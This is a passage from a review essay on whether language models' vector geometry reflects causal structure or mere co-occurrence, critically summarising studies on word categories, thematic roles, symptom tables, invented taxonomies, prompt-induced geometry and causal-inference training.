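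Finally, causal pairs should differ from non-causal pairs that have the same co-occurrence. The pairs should match both on M* and in how similar their neighbouring words are, because second-order co-occurrence kept the months in a circle even without direct co-occurrence between them. If the geometry still separates causal from non-causal pairs, association between the two words can't explain the result. The information could still come from the text, for example from how often *causes* stands between the two words, which a table of pairs doesn't record.

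## Comparisons of model geometry with human and expert judgements

Most studies that compare a model's geometry with an outside standard test whether its vectors are arranged as people or experts would arrange the same concepts. This is a broader question than whether the geometry distinguishes causes from effects. The standard may be a set of ratings, the categories from a psychology experiment or a table of symptoms. A good match is informative only if rival explanations predict a worse one, so how much a study shows depends heavily on which rival explanations it tests.

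### Categories against scenes

Kacmajor and colleagues summarise experiments from 2019 that compared two ways of estimating how closely words are related. Knowledge-based methods measure the distance between two words in a hand-built network such as WordNet, and distributional methods compare word vectors. The knowledge-based methods matched people's ratings poorly on thematic pairs, and the distributional methods matched them poorly on taxonomic pairs.

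Researchers have produced taxonomic vectors by training word2vec on text generated from WordNet. A program follows WordNet's links at random and writes down each word it reaches. In this text, *robin* tends to appear near *bird* instead of *nest*, so word2vec produces vectors arranged by kind. Vectors trained on ordinary text also come from co-occurrence, but the words in that text occur together for different reasons. By the same reasoning, word2vec would place causes near their effects if it were trained on text in which the words for causes and their effects mostly appeared together.

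Newer vectors mix similarity and relatedness. *Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models* uses 659 word pairs that people had rated for both. Its vectors include one set from BERT, a 2018 model that learns to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, and another from an OpenAI model designed to produce vectors for comparing texts.

| Measure | Correlation with taxonomic ratings | Correlation with thematic ratings |
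|---|---|---|
| Cosine between BERT vectors | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Cosine between OpenAI vectors | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Similarity in WordNet | 0.62 | −0.37 |
| Trained scorer | 0.67 | 0.51 |

The scorer in the last row is a small neural network that takes as input eight WordNet features and the OpenAI vectors for the two words. It was trained on 71,346 pairs that three language models had rated for both relations. It predicted thematic ratings far better than the cosine between the OpenAI vectors did. Part of the improvement may come from the WordNet features or the other models' ratings. Even so, a low correlation with the cosine doesn't show that the vectors lack information about a relation.

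Correlations over many pairs also don't show whether a word is closer to another word from its category or to one from the same scene. *Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling* describes a direct comparison of this kind, using 68 words that children learn early, such as names of animals, foods and vehicles. The researchers trained eight small BERT models from scratch on either 10 million or 100 million words. Some models were trained on ordinary spelling, and others on a continuous stream of speech sounds, with or without markers for phrase boundaries and intonation. For each word, they averaged its last-layer hidden states over up to 30 excerpts from conversations with children.

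Each trial compared a target word with a word from the same category, a thematically related word from another category and an unrelated word. The thematic word was *water* for *boat* and *foot* for *shoe*. The table shows the proportion of the 300 trials in which the same-category word had the higher cosine similarity to the target. Guessing would give 0.50.

| Input | Training words | Closer than the thematic word | Closer than the unrelated word |
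|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spelling | 10 million | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Ordinary spelling | 100 million | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| Speech sounds, phrase boundaries and intonation | 10 million | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Speech sounds, phrase boundaries and intonation | 100 million | 0.61 | 0.75 |

Across all eight models, the scores against thematic words ranged from 0.49 to 0.61, with a standard error of about 0.03. The model trained on 100 million words in ordinary spelling scored 0.86 at separating related words from unrelated ones, but its geometry reflected categories barely more than scenes. Without the comparison against thematic words, the 0.86 would have looked like good evidence of taxonomic organisation.

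Clustering can mislead in the same way. An algorithm sorted the 68 words into six groups, which were scored against the true categories from 0 (random) to 1 (perfect). The best score with the main clustering method was 0.64, from a model trained on 100 million words of speech sounds with phrase boundaries but no intonation. In the direct test against thematic words, the same model scored only 0.54.

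The models are very small, and the researchers trained each one only once. The thematic pairs also cover several relations, including producer and product (*cow* and *milk*) and object and place (*boat* and *water*), so a pooled score can't show whether a model treats these two differently.

### Human categories and their typical members

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, tested categories in more than 40 models with up to 72 billion parameters. They used 1,049 items in 34 categories from three classic psychology studies of the 1970s, in which people had also rated how typical each item was of its category (a robin, for instance, is a typical bird).

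The researchers sorted each model's vectors into as many clusters as people had categories, then scored the agreement between the clusters and the human categories with a measure that is about 0 for random groupings and 1 for identical ones. The models' input embeddings averaged about 0.45, and the hidden states at each model's best layer reached about 0.55. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger. Word2vec also came close to the best scores of recent models. Since word2vec's geometry can be derived from co-occurrence counts, co-occurrence is enough to produce this level of agreement with human categories.

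Shani and colleagues also followed one model, OLMo-7B, through 57 stages of training. The agreement rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps, then improved slowly. This fits the mathematical result that simple models learn the strongest patterns in the co-occurrence matrix first, although Shani and colleagues did not test that explanation.

The models did much worse on typicality. If the geometry reflected typicality, *robin* would have a higher cosine similarity to *bird* than *penguin* does. The correlation between these similarities and people's ratings was below 0.2 for most models, though BERT's input embeddings reached 0.38. The layers that separated the categories best were generally worse at typicality than the input embeddings.

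Typicality is relevant to causal structure because Rehder's participants used causal links to judge how well an object fitted a category. But the 1970s ratings don't separate causal knowledge from everything else that makes a robin a good example of a bird. The cosine also depends on how writers use the word *bird*, so the low correlations don't show whether the models lack causal knowledge.

Shani and colleagues go on to argue that models compress concepts more efficiently than people do. They score a set of categories by adding two quantities, and a lower total counts as more efficient. The first is the information that a category gives about which item one has in mind:

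complexity = log₂ N − (1/N) Σ n log₂ n,

where N is the number of items and n is the number in each category. Eight items in two groups of four have a complexity of 3 − 2 = 1 bit, and eight items in eight separate groups have a complexity of 3 bits. The second quantity, distortion, is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the average vector of its category.

The clusters from the models had lower distortion than the human categories. We would expect this, because the clustering algorithm, k-means, works by reducing distortion, whereas people did not choose their categories to fit the distances between a model's vectors. The difference is therefore weak evidence that people and models organise concepts on different principles.

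### Hidden states and a model's own associations

Researchers can also compare a model's geometry with the model's own answers. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) gave eight models two word tasks from psychology, using the same 5,000 nouns for both. In the forced-choice task, a model saw a cue with 16 other nouns and picked the two most closely related to it. Over 313 trials, each cue appeared once with every other noun. In the free-association task, the model produced five words in response to the cue, and the researchers repeated this 126 times.

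They then treated the answers much like counts of neighbouring words. Each cue has a row of numbers recording how often the model gave each response, and two cues are similar if their rows are similar. *Dog* and *wolf* could therefore count as similar because both led to *fur*, even if neither led to the other. The table gives the correlations between several sets of similarities and those among the hidden states, averaged over models, layers and prompts.

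| Similarities compared with the hidden states | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Hidden states of the other seven models | 0.74 |
| Forced choice | 0.43 |
| FastText, a set of static word vectors | 0.20 |
| Free association | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 |

Schiekiera and colleagues give a statistical explanation for the gap between the two tasks. Forced choice draws every response from a fixed list, so different cues have many responses in common. In free association the responses are scattered over an open vocabulary, so two cues may share only a few, and the similarities calculated from them are noisy. The gap does not clearly show that hidden states reflect shared categories more than association, because the forced-choice prompt asked for related words, which could share either a category or a scene with the cue.

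The prompt also affects the strength of the correlation and the layer where it peaks. When the researchers averaged each noun's hidden states over 50 ordinary sentences, the correlation with forced choice was 0.35, and it peaked about 72% of the way through the network. When the prompt asked for the meaning of the word, the correlation rose to 0.43. With this prompt and two similar ones, it peaked about 30% of the way through. A claim about a model's geometry is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the layer and the prompt.

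The strongest match was between different models, possibly because they were trained on similar text. Models trained on the same text can also learn the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't make the geometry accurate.

### Who did what to whom

Word similarities can't show whether a model keeps track of who acts on whom in a sentence. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* tests this with BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, which date from 2018 to 2023. The researchers wrote 94 sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author", in which the lawyer is the agent and the author is the patient. They compared each with four variants. (Linguists call agent and patient "thematic roles", but this has little to do with thematic relations such as dog and leash.)

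| Variant | Same agent and patient? | Similarity rank in all four models | People's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author saved the lawyer | No | 1 | Low |
| The author was saved by the lawyer | Yes | 2 | High |
| The attorney rescued the writer | Yes | 3 | High |
| The attorney was rescued by the writer | No | 4 | Low |

In every model, the most similar variant reversed the event but kept the words and the active form. The 117 people in the analysis rated the two variants with the same meaning as more similar than the two with the opposite meaning.

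To find out whether a smaller part of the hidden states encodes the roles, the researchers wrote 1,200 sentences about giving, using 12 grammatical structures. They trained a classifier on pairs of sentences with ten of the structures, then tested whether it could tell if two sentences with the other two structures had the same agent and patient. Most accuracies were below 0.60, and guessing would give 0.50. The best layer, in GPT-2, averaged about 0.63, but its accuracy ranged from 0.32 to 0.995 depending on which structures the researchers held out.

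Attention gave a clearer result. Each layer has several attention heads, which weight the other tokens in different ways. A classifier using one head in BERT reached 0.79. In this head, the verb gave more weight to the agent than to the patient in most of the structures, wherever the two words appeared. The researchers tested attention only in BERT because their method needed a model whose tokens can attend to later ones.

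This matters for causation because "smoking causes cancer" and "cancer causes smoking" also differ only in which noun fills which role. If their vectors are almost the same, a similarity search will confuse them, as the nearest-sentence method of Zečević and colleagues did. The result for BERT's attention head shows that a model can extract the direction of an event even when similarity between whole sentences mostly reflects words and syntax. But a model could record that *smoking* is the subject of *causes* without predicting what would happen if people stopped smoking.

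### Water words and temperatures

The studies so far compare concepts one pair at a time. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* instead compares two whole sets of concepts: 18 words for forms of water and a scale of temperatures. For example, *ice* goes with −10 °C and *boiling water* with 100 °C.

The researchers computed a vector for each concept in Gemma 2 2B by averaging the model's hidden states over texts that expressed the concept and subtracting the average over texts that did not. They generated the texts partly with another language model, and checked that the water texts contained no numerical temperatures and the temperature texts contained no water words. They calculated the step from one concept to another, such as from *icy water* to *boiling water*, by subtracting the first concept's vector from the second's.

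There are 49 such steps among the water words, and each has a counterpart among the temperatures, in this case the step from 1 °C to 100 °C. For each set, the researchers tabulated the cosine distances between every pair of steps. Correlating the two tables shows whether steps that are similar for water are also similar for temperature. The rank correlation at layer 10 was 0.62.

To estimate the match expected by chance, they shuffled which water word went with which temperature 5,000 times and recalculated the match each time. The average was 0.31, and 95% of the shuffles gave less than about 0.41. The average is above zero because two steps that share a starting point or an end point tend to be similar in both tables, whichever labels they have. The real match of 0.62 is clearly better than chance, but the shuffled data averages half that.

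The two sets share very little direction, with an average cosine of only 0.07 between a step from one water word to another and the matching step between temperatures. They are related like two copies of a map, one lying on the floor and the other hanging on a wall. All the distances between towns match, but few of the arrows between towns point the same way. The same match in arrangement appeared in OLMo-3.1-32B and Qwen3-32B.

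They interpret this as relational knowledge that makes it easy for a model to compare water with temperature. A simpler explanation is that both sets have an order. Karkada and colleagues derive that items on a scale lie along a curve if their co-occurrence falls with their distance on the scale. Two scales with the same pattern of co-occurrence would have curves of the same shape, even if no text ever connected them. Without such a connection, the curves would also lie in different dimensions, so the matching steps would be nearly orthogonal, as they are here.

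Shuffling the labels can't rule out a shared order as the explanation, because it destroys the order along with any special link between water and temperature. A better control would match the water words with an unrelated scale, such as ages or prices, in the same order and with the same spacing. If the correlation were still about 0.6, a shared order would explain the result. If it fell to about 0.3, the claim about relational knowledge would be much stronger. The correlation was already 0.56 at the earliest layer tested, so later processing adds little to the match.

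The researchers also tested metaphors by pairing eleven words for war with words for argument, such as *attack* with *criticise* and *weapon* with *evidence*. The arrangement of the war words matched that of the argument words better than chance at every layer tested in all three models. The pairs have no natural order, so a shared order cannot explain this. The match may arise because most pairs link an action with an action or a thing with a thing, and shuffling breaks up these links too. It may also arise because people often write about arguments in the language of war. The texts used to make the vectors avoided such phrases, but the models' original training text would have contained many of them.

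The other comparisons gave mixed results. Words for size and importance matched, but both sets are ordered, which may explain the match. Words for food and ideas matched less reliably, and in Gemma the result at layer 10 disappeared when the researchers removed one pair whose vectors worked poorly. They also compared five professions using six shared roles, with a doctor, patient and clinic corresponding to a lawyer, client and law firm. Only two of the ten pairs of professions matched better than chance. The researchers suggest the professions were too similar. With just six roles, the test also had little power to detect a match.

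Heating water turns it to steam, so a causal relation connects these two sets of concepts, but a correlation between two tables of distances can't show which way the causation runs. The researchers also note that they haven't shown that the models use the arrangement. Showing this requires intervening on the hidden states.

### Mental-health communities and their symptoms

Expert knowledge is a more demanding standard than everyday word pairs. In *Do LLM Embedding Spaces Recover Expert Structure?*, Zhu, Duan and Li (2026) used posts from 28 Reddit communities. Seventeen covered mental health topics, such as depression, anxiety and ADHD, and eleven covered other subjects, such as jokes, fitness and personal finance. Two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, turned each post into a vector. The researchers averaged the vectors for each community and measured the cosine distances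 between the averages.

The comparison used a table of 14 symptoms, including low mood, worry, poor sleep and tiredness. Two annotators, one with a background in clinical psychology and the other in computational linguistics, decided which symptoms were characteristic of each community, using the community's own description and rules and standard psychiatric frameworks. The annotators agreed on 94% of the entries, and a third person settled the rest.

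The distance between two communities is the share of their symptoms that they don't have in common:

distance = 1 − (symptoms in both) / (symptoms in either).

The table lists irritability, poor sleep, tiredness and poor concentration for both ADHD and anxiety, and worry for anxiety alone. The distance between ADHD and anxiety is therefore 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. Anxiety and health anxiety are further apart, at 1 − 4/6 = 0.33.

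The researchers compared this expert table with the models' distances before and after fine-tuning, which further trained the models to identify which community a post came from. The models received no symptom labels.

| Communities | Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 about mental health | 0.6 billion | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| 17 about mental health | 4 billion | 0.63 | 0.76 |
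| All 28 | 0.6 billion | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| All 28 | 4 billion | 0.74 | 0.79 |

The correlations for all 28 communities are higher but less informative. The expert table assigns no symptoms to the 11 communities that are not about mental health, so much of the table records only whether a community is about mental health. A table containing only that division correlates with the expert table at 0.71, about as well as the smaller model did before fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the result for the 17 mental-health communities as the main one. That correlation of 0.54 shows that the original vectors reflected some finer differences, although its confidence interval is wide, from 0.40 to 0.66.

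Fine-tuning improved the match even though the task required only the names of the communities. This may be because communities with similar symptoms produce similar posts, so they stay close together while training pushes the others apart.

Communities could also seem similar because their members write in the same tone or about the same events. The researchers made further tables for these features and calculated how much of the match with the expert table remained after allowing for each one. The results for the smaller model were:

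| Feature removed | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Emotional tone of the words | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Style, such as sentence length | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Use of emotional and social vocabulary | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Topics of the posts | 0.42 | 0.47 |

Topic explains the most, but a substantial correlation remains. Judging by the starting values of 0.70 and 0.76, these figures seem to cover all 28 communities. If so, some of the 0.42 that is left may reflect the division between mental health and everything else, and the controls don't show how much of the match among the 17 communities would persist. Removing topic may also remove some of the structure the researchers were looking for, since posts about lying awake at night, for example, share a topic partly because the people writing them share a symptom.

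### Shared symptoms and shared causes

Two conditions can have the same symptom for different reasons. In the expert table, ADHD and anxiety differ only in worry. Suppose worry keeps people with anxiety awake. A treatment that reduced worry would improve their sleep but would not help people with ADHD who sleep badly for another reason. The table gives both conditions the same entry for poor sleep, so a model could match the table perfectly without any information about which treatment would work.

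One cause can also lead to different symptoms. After the same accident, one person may become depressed and another may have flashbacks. These two people would be close together in a table of shared causes but far apart in a table of symptoms. An expert could reasonably make either table, just as students with advanced scientific training sorted phenomena by causal structure and beginners sorted them by subject.

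Even a good correlation with a table of causes could arise indirectly, through shared symptoms. Suppose experts made such a table for the 17 communities, and it correlated at 0.7 with the table of symptoms. After fine-tuning, the smaller model's distances correlated at 0.71 with the table of symptoms, so they would correlate with the table of causes at about 0.71 × 0.7 = 0.50 even if they contained no further information about causes. Researchers would have to control for shared symptoms before treating any of that 0.50 as evidence of causal structure.

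A correlation with a reference shows that the geometry contains information that varies with the reference. To test whether that information is specifically causal, researchers need concepts for which causes predict one arrangement and categories or scenes predict another. The food webs of Shafto and colleagues separated causes from categories, because a disease can pass between a predator and its prey even if the two species are not closely related. None of the comparisons above used a reference of that kind.

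## Experiments that control what the model reads

If *robin* lies close to *sparrow* in a trained model, researchers can't easily tell why. The two words appear together in lists of garden birds and alongside the same other words, and many sentences state that robins and sparrows are birds. Removing one of these patterns from the text often leaves another. The months, for example, stayed in a circle even without any direct co-occurrence between them.

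Invented words avoid this problem. A model has never read *bisder* or *ruper*, so researchers can write every sentence that contains them and change one feature of the text at a time.

### A taxonomy of invented entities

In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) trained language models on facts about eight invented entities arranged in a tree. The top of the tree splits into two branches, each branch into two more, and each of those into two entities. Every splitting point has two invented properties, such as "gruffles deakly", which all the entities below it inherit. Each entity therefore inherits six properties. It shares all six with its sibling, four with each of its two cousins and two with each of the other four entities.

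Each sentence in the text states one of these facts, such as "It is known that bisder gruffles deakly." None names a category or compares two entities. Sobotka and colleagues mixed the sentences into the training of Pythia and OLMo 2 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. Both are families of open models whose developers also published copies saved partway through training. For 5,000 training steps, four of the 32 passages in each batch were about the invented entities, and the rest came from the model's usual training text. Excluding padding, the invented sentences made up about 2–4% of the text.

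The test was a form of property induction. One entity received an extra property, the probe property, which never appeared with its sibling, the target. Each of the six entities outside this pair received an extra property of its own, to serve as a control. The researchers then measured how probable the model found each extra property for the target:

induction advantage = average over prompts of [log P(probe | target) − average over controls of log P(control | target)]

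The target never had any of these properties in training, so recall can't produce a difference. A positive value means the model extends a new property more readily from a sibling than from a more distant entity. With natural logarithms, an advantage of 0.69 would make the probe property twice as likely as a typical control. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers supplied the verb, scored only the adverb, and matched the adverbs in length. Ten of the twelve test sentence frames were new to the model.

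Pythia 160M and OLMo 2 1B gave the highest probability to facts they had read, a lower one to the sibling's property, and the lowest to the controls. When the researchers left out the inherited properties, the gap between the sibling's property and the controls disappeared, so chance resemblances between the invented names don't explain the effect.

The hidden states changed too. The further down the tree two entities shared a branch, the higher the cosine between their hidden states became. A clustering algorithm that joined the entities into pairs, and then joined the pairs, failed to recover the tree before the models read the invented sentences. Afterward, it recovered the whole tree from OLMo 2 1B and nearly all of it from Pythia 160M. The algorithm always produces a tree of this shape, so only the placement of the entities is evidence. Eight entities can be placed in such a tree in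 315 different ways, so a perfect match would be unlikely by chance.

### Why second-order co-occurrence is enough

In this experiment, a taxonomy doesn't need first-order co-occurrence, where words of the same kind appear together. Nava and Wyart's results couldn't show whether it does, because such words tend to appear together in Wikipedia. Here, each sentence mentions only one entity, and the passage for each level of the tree covers all eight entities in random order, so siblings appear near each other no more often than unrelated entities do. Siblings differ from unrelated entities only in how many properties they share, which is second-order co-occurrence.

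The method used for the four seasons shows how the tree follows from these counts. If we make a table of how many inherited properties each pair of entities has in common, its eigenvectors and eigenvalues are:

| Pattern | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| All eight entities alike | 6 + 6 + (2 × 4) + (4 × 2) = 28 |
| One half of the tree against the other | 6 + 6 + (2 × 4) − (4 × 2) = 12 |
| One pair of siblings against their cousins | 6 + 6 − (2 × 4) = 4 |
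| One entity against its sibling | 6 − 6 = 0 |

Broad divisions again come before narrow ones. The zero in the last row means that the inherited properties don't distinguish siblings. A model that relied only on these properties would treat siblings as interchangeable and extend a new property from one to the other. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli derived a similar result for simple linear networks in 2019, and Sobotka and colleagues wanted to know whether it also holds for transformers trained on ordinary text.

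None of the invented sentences states that one property produces another or that one entity affects another, so a taxonomic geometry and inferences that follow it can arise without any knowledge of causes. But Sobotka and colleagues didn't alter the hidden states, so they haven't shown that the model's inferences depend on the arrangement found by clustering.

### Model size and forgetting

Larger models showed a smaller induction advantage. Among the Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the smallest had the strongest effect, and OLMo 2 1B had a stronger effect than the 7B version. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a large model can quickly memorise each fact separately, whereas a small one saves capacity by representing what the entities have in common. The larger Pythia models did memorise the facts faster, which supports this explanation. However, each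 model kept the learning rate from its original training, so size may not have been the only difference. All the models also read the same amount of invented text, although developers usually train larger models on more data.

By contrast, models that had already been trained on more ordinary text generally acquired a stronger induction advantage, even though none of that text mentioned the invented entities.

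Once the invented sentences about the taxonomy stopped, both the memorised facts and the induction advantage faded within a few hundred steps. When the researchers instead regrouped the same names into a new tree, the old grouping faded, and the models learned the new grouping less well than models that had never seen the old one.

Real taxonomies are larger and have exceptions, and few real facts appear in every batch. In early trials with sparser sentences, the models didn't memorise the facts. But when the researchers made the batch 32 times larger for Pythia 160M, which cut the share of invented text to about 0.1%, the model still favoured the sibling's property, though the difference took longer to appear.

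### Geometry created by a prompt

A model can also form a new geometry while reading a prompt, without any change to its weights. In the experiments of *ICLR* (2025), whose title stands for "in-context learning of representations", familiar words serve as labels for the points of a network, such as a grid or a ring. The prompt records a random walk, listing the word at one point, then the word at a neighbouring point, and so on. Once the walk is long enough, the hidden states suddenly rearrange to match the network. The measure of this is the Dirichlet energy,

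E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²,

where the sum runs over all pairs of connected points and hᵢ is the vector for the word at point i. The energy falls as connected points move closer together.

In a random walk, each word appears next to a word from a connected point, so the new geometry could come from first-order co-occurrence within the prompt. The geometry may also be of limited use to the model. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) describes tests in which a model reads a random walk, then several words of instruction, and then has to name a valid next point. Models had difficulty even though their hidden states had come to reflect the network.

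David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, stated the structure as a rule instead. For example, they told the model that the usual calendar no longer applied and that the only valid order of the days began with Wednesday, then Monday. They took the hidden state at the end of each prompt, from a layer about three-quarters of the way through the network, and averaged it over many questions about the same day. They used RSA to compare the arrangement of the seven averages with the stated order and with the ordinary one.

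In Gemma 31B, the correlation was 0.87 with the stated order and −0.03 with the ordinary one. The correlation was also higher with the stated order when the prompt only mentioned a day or put it in a short story, so the effect didn't require questions about the order. Random walks had been less effective on weekdays. As David and Fomin describe, the ordinary weekly ring had remained in the strongest directions in those experiments, and the new network appeared only in weaker ones.

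A rule could also change the type of shape. When the prompt put the seven days in a cycle, their hidden states formed a ring. When it made some days the "parents" of others, the days separated into layers by their depth in the tree, with a correlation of about 0.67 in both Gemma 31B and Qwen 27B. The effect extended to unrelated nouns such as *apple*, *river* and *chair*, which have no usual order or hierarchy that the models could have learned in training. However, the hidden states mainly reflect depth. Parents and children were the pairs furthest apart, and David and Fomin don't claim that the geometry reproduces the whole tree.

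Another experiment tested whether the shapes came from co-occurrence in the prompt. Shuffling the statements about the tree, so that siblings no longer appeared together, left the depth layers almost unchanged but made siblings less tightly grouped. For the cycle, the measure was the ratio of the distance between the last and first days to the distance between other neighbours, where a ratio of 1 means that the ring is closed.

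| What the prompt contains | Gemma 31B | Qwen 27B |
|---|---|---|
| A list of the days | 2.09 | 1.96 |
| The list, with the first and last days also named together | 2.19 | 1.84 |
| A statement by position number that the last leads to the first | 1.47 | 1.85 |
| A direct statement that the last leads to the first | 1.09 | 1.36 |

In Gemma, naming the two days together did nothing to close the ring, but stating their relation did, even when the names were not side by side. The result for Qwen is less clear because only the direct statement had much effect, and it also put the names together. The Gemma result is still good evidence that a stated relation can shape a geometry in ways co-occurrence alone can't explain.

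### Swapping one day for another

David and Fomin tested whether the answers depend on the hidden states. They asked the model which day follows another, say Monday, and replaced the hidden state for *Monday* with the one for *Thursday* from the same prompt. Gemma 31B then always named the day after Thursday, using the stated order if the prompt had redefined the week and the ordinary order otherwise. Replacing the hidden state with a random vector of the same length produced these answers only at the chance rate.

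The table gives the RSA correlations for weekdays and the share of swaps that produced the right day at the layer where the swap worked best. Chance for the swaps is 0.14.

| Model | RSA, stated order | RSA, ordinary order | Swap, redefined week | Swap, ordinary week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma E2B | 0.60 | −0.06 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Gemma E4B | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 12B | 0.81 | −0.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
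| Gemma 31B | 0.87 | −0.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 4B | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 9B | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 27B | 0.67 | −0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Small models often formed a rough version of the stated order, but only the larger ones passed both swap tests perfectly. In the smaller models, the swap worked only in early layers, where it has much the same effect as changing the word in the prompt. A researcher who studied only a small model might therefore miss a mechanism that a larger model in the same family has.

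The swap shows that the answer depends on which day the hidden state identifies, but not that the model uses the ring, since a model that found *Thursday* in the list and read off the next entry would give the same answers. David and Fomin acknowledge that they haven't identified which direction in the hidden states carries the effect. They found that the hidden states at the day's own token, where they made the swap, still followed the ordinary order, and that the stated order emerged only towards the end of the sentence.

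Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, gave models lists of facts such as "Alice eats the apple" and "Bob eats the pear", and measured how the last hidden state changed when the question switched from Alice to Bob. The average change mostly reflected the fact's position in the list, regardless of whom the fact was about. In lists of four new facts, adding the vector for the move from one position to another made Qwen2.5-7B answer with the fact at the new position 84% of the time. This worked 54% of the time in a Gemma model and 36% in a Llama model, while random vectors almost never worked. Part of what looks like a map of concepts could therefore reflect where each item appeared in the prompt. However, list position alone can't explain David and Fomin's closed ring, because the first and last items are neighbours in the ring but furthest apart in the list.

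RSA also can't detect the direction of the cycle, since reversing the order of the days leaves every distance the same. Yet the larger models usually named the *next* day correctly, so they must represent a direction that a table of similarities doesn't show. David and Fomin leave directed acyclic graphs, which represent most causal models, for future work.

### Stored knowledge or a structure built for the task

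The models could use the invented taxonomy when the prompt gave no information about who shared which properties, so it was stored in their weights. The order imposed on *apple*, *river* and *chair* must have come from the prompt. David and Fomin leave open whether the model builds a new arrangement for the days of the week or modifies its stored one.

Sobotka and colleagues trained Pythia 1B and OLMo 2 1B on the inherited properties alone, then introduced the extra properties in a prompt. The models extended a new property to the entity's sibling, so they were applying a stored taxonomy to new information. When the prompt contained examples that implied a different grouping, the models shifted to the prompt's grouping as the number of examples grew.

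Stored knowledge may also influence how a prompt changes the geometry. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, measured how the hidden states of about 1,000 words moved when the prompt drew attention to, for example, a concept's category or a typical situation involving it. The words moved in different directions, and the main one accounted for at most 15% of the variation. But words with many close neighbours moved less, and the similarities among movements in one model helped predict the movements of other words in another model. Because the models were trained separately, this suggests that what a model learns in training partly determines how a prompt rearranges its concepts.

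### Training on statements about events

To separate causal knowledge from co-occurrence, researchers would have to vary the causal relations while keeping the co-occurrences the same. Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, come closest, although they tested the model's answers and not its geometry. They invented 100 events with names such as *event12*, drew a causal graph among them, and trained Llama 2 7B on sentences that gave only the order in time. Two versions of the text described the same relations between the same pairs of events, but one always mentioned the earlier event first ("X preceded Y") and the other always mentioned it second ("Y followed X").

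The researchers then tested pairs in which X really was the cause, worded with either the cause or the effect first. The table shows how often the model chose the right direction.

| Order in the training text | Test wording "X causes Y" | Test wording "Y is caused by X" |
|---|---|---|
| Cause always first | 93% | 2% |
| Effect always first | 0% | 100% |

The model had learned which event the text mentioned first, rather than which happened first or which caused the other. The 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 made the same mistake.

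Varying the word order in even 10% of the sentences reduced this reliance on position. With fully mixed wording, the 7B model correctly rejected the idea that a later event caused an earlier one in 77% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. But the models also tended to conclude that the earlier event caused the later one, and larger models made this error more often. Training on sentences such as "If X had not happened, Y would not have happened", which do support a causal conclusion, didn't help the 7B model. It identified the cause in 29% of cases, slightly below the 33% expected from guessing. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can infer, but the experiment shows how easily word order can be mistaken for causal direction.

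### Training on interventions

A stricter test uses data in which the correlation and the causal effect have opposite signs. Suppose doctors give the highest doses of a helpful drug to the sickest patients. Patients on high doses then recover less often, although raising any one patient's dose would help. Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, created numerical worlds of this kind, with X in place of the dose, Y in place of recovery, and a hidden variable in place of illness severity. Small transformers with 26 million parameters learned to predict what would happen to Y if X were set to a given value.

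Each model read a few records from a world before making its predictions. Some records were observations, and others reported what happened after an intervention on X. The table shows the results for three models on the same 50 worlds. Each model was trained and tested with a different mix of records.

| Records in the prompt | Right direction | Almost no effect | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
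| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Observations and interventions | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventions only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The model given both observations and interventions often followed the correlation even though its prompt contained the evidence against it. When Xun removed the observations from the prompts, without retraining the model, it got the direction right in seven of nine worlds. The model had learned to use interventions, but observations in the prompt interfered.

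X had a positive effect on Y in every one of these worlds, so a model could have scored well by always predicting an increase. Xun therefore retrained the models on worlds with both positive and negative effects. The model trained only on interventions still followed the true effect, recovering about 74% of its size on average, while the model trained on mixed evidence showed almost no response. But on worlds adapted from another benchmark, even the intervention-only model leaned towards positive answers. Text on a real subject usually mixes reports of experiments with descriptions of what tends to go together, so this problem may be relevant to language models too, although Xun didn't test any on text.

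Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, looked for causal models inside a transformer trained by next-token prediction on data from many systems of linear equations with random noise. For some systems, the training data included interventions but no counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened in a particular case if one variable had been different. For example, suppose Y = 2X + noise, and we observe X = 1 and Y = 3. The noise must have been 1, so if X had been 0, Y would have been 1. Answering such a question requires knowing the equation and which variable causes the other, as well as the observed values.

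The network correctly answered counterfactual questions about systems for which it had never seen one. It must therefore have combined what it had learned about each system with a general method for answering counterfactual questions. Butkus and Kriegeskorte also decoded a system's causal model from the network's hidden states. When they altered the causal model in those states, the network's output changed in predictable ways. This is strong evidence that next-token prediction can lead a network to represent and use causal structure. But the training data included interventions, which supply the information about causal direction that observations lack, and the network worked with simple equations rather than ordinary language.

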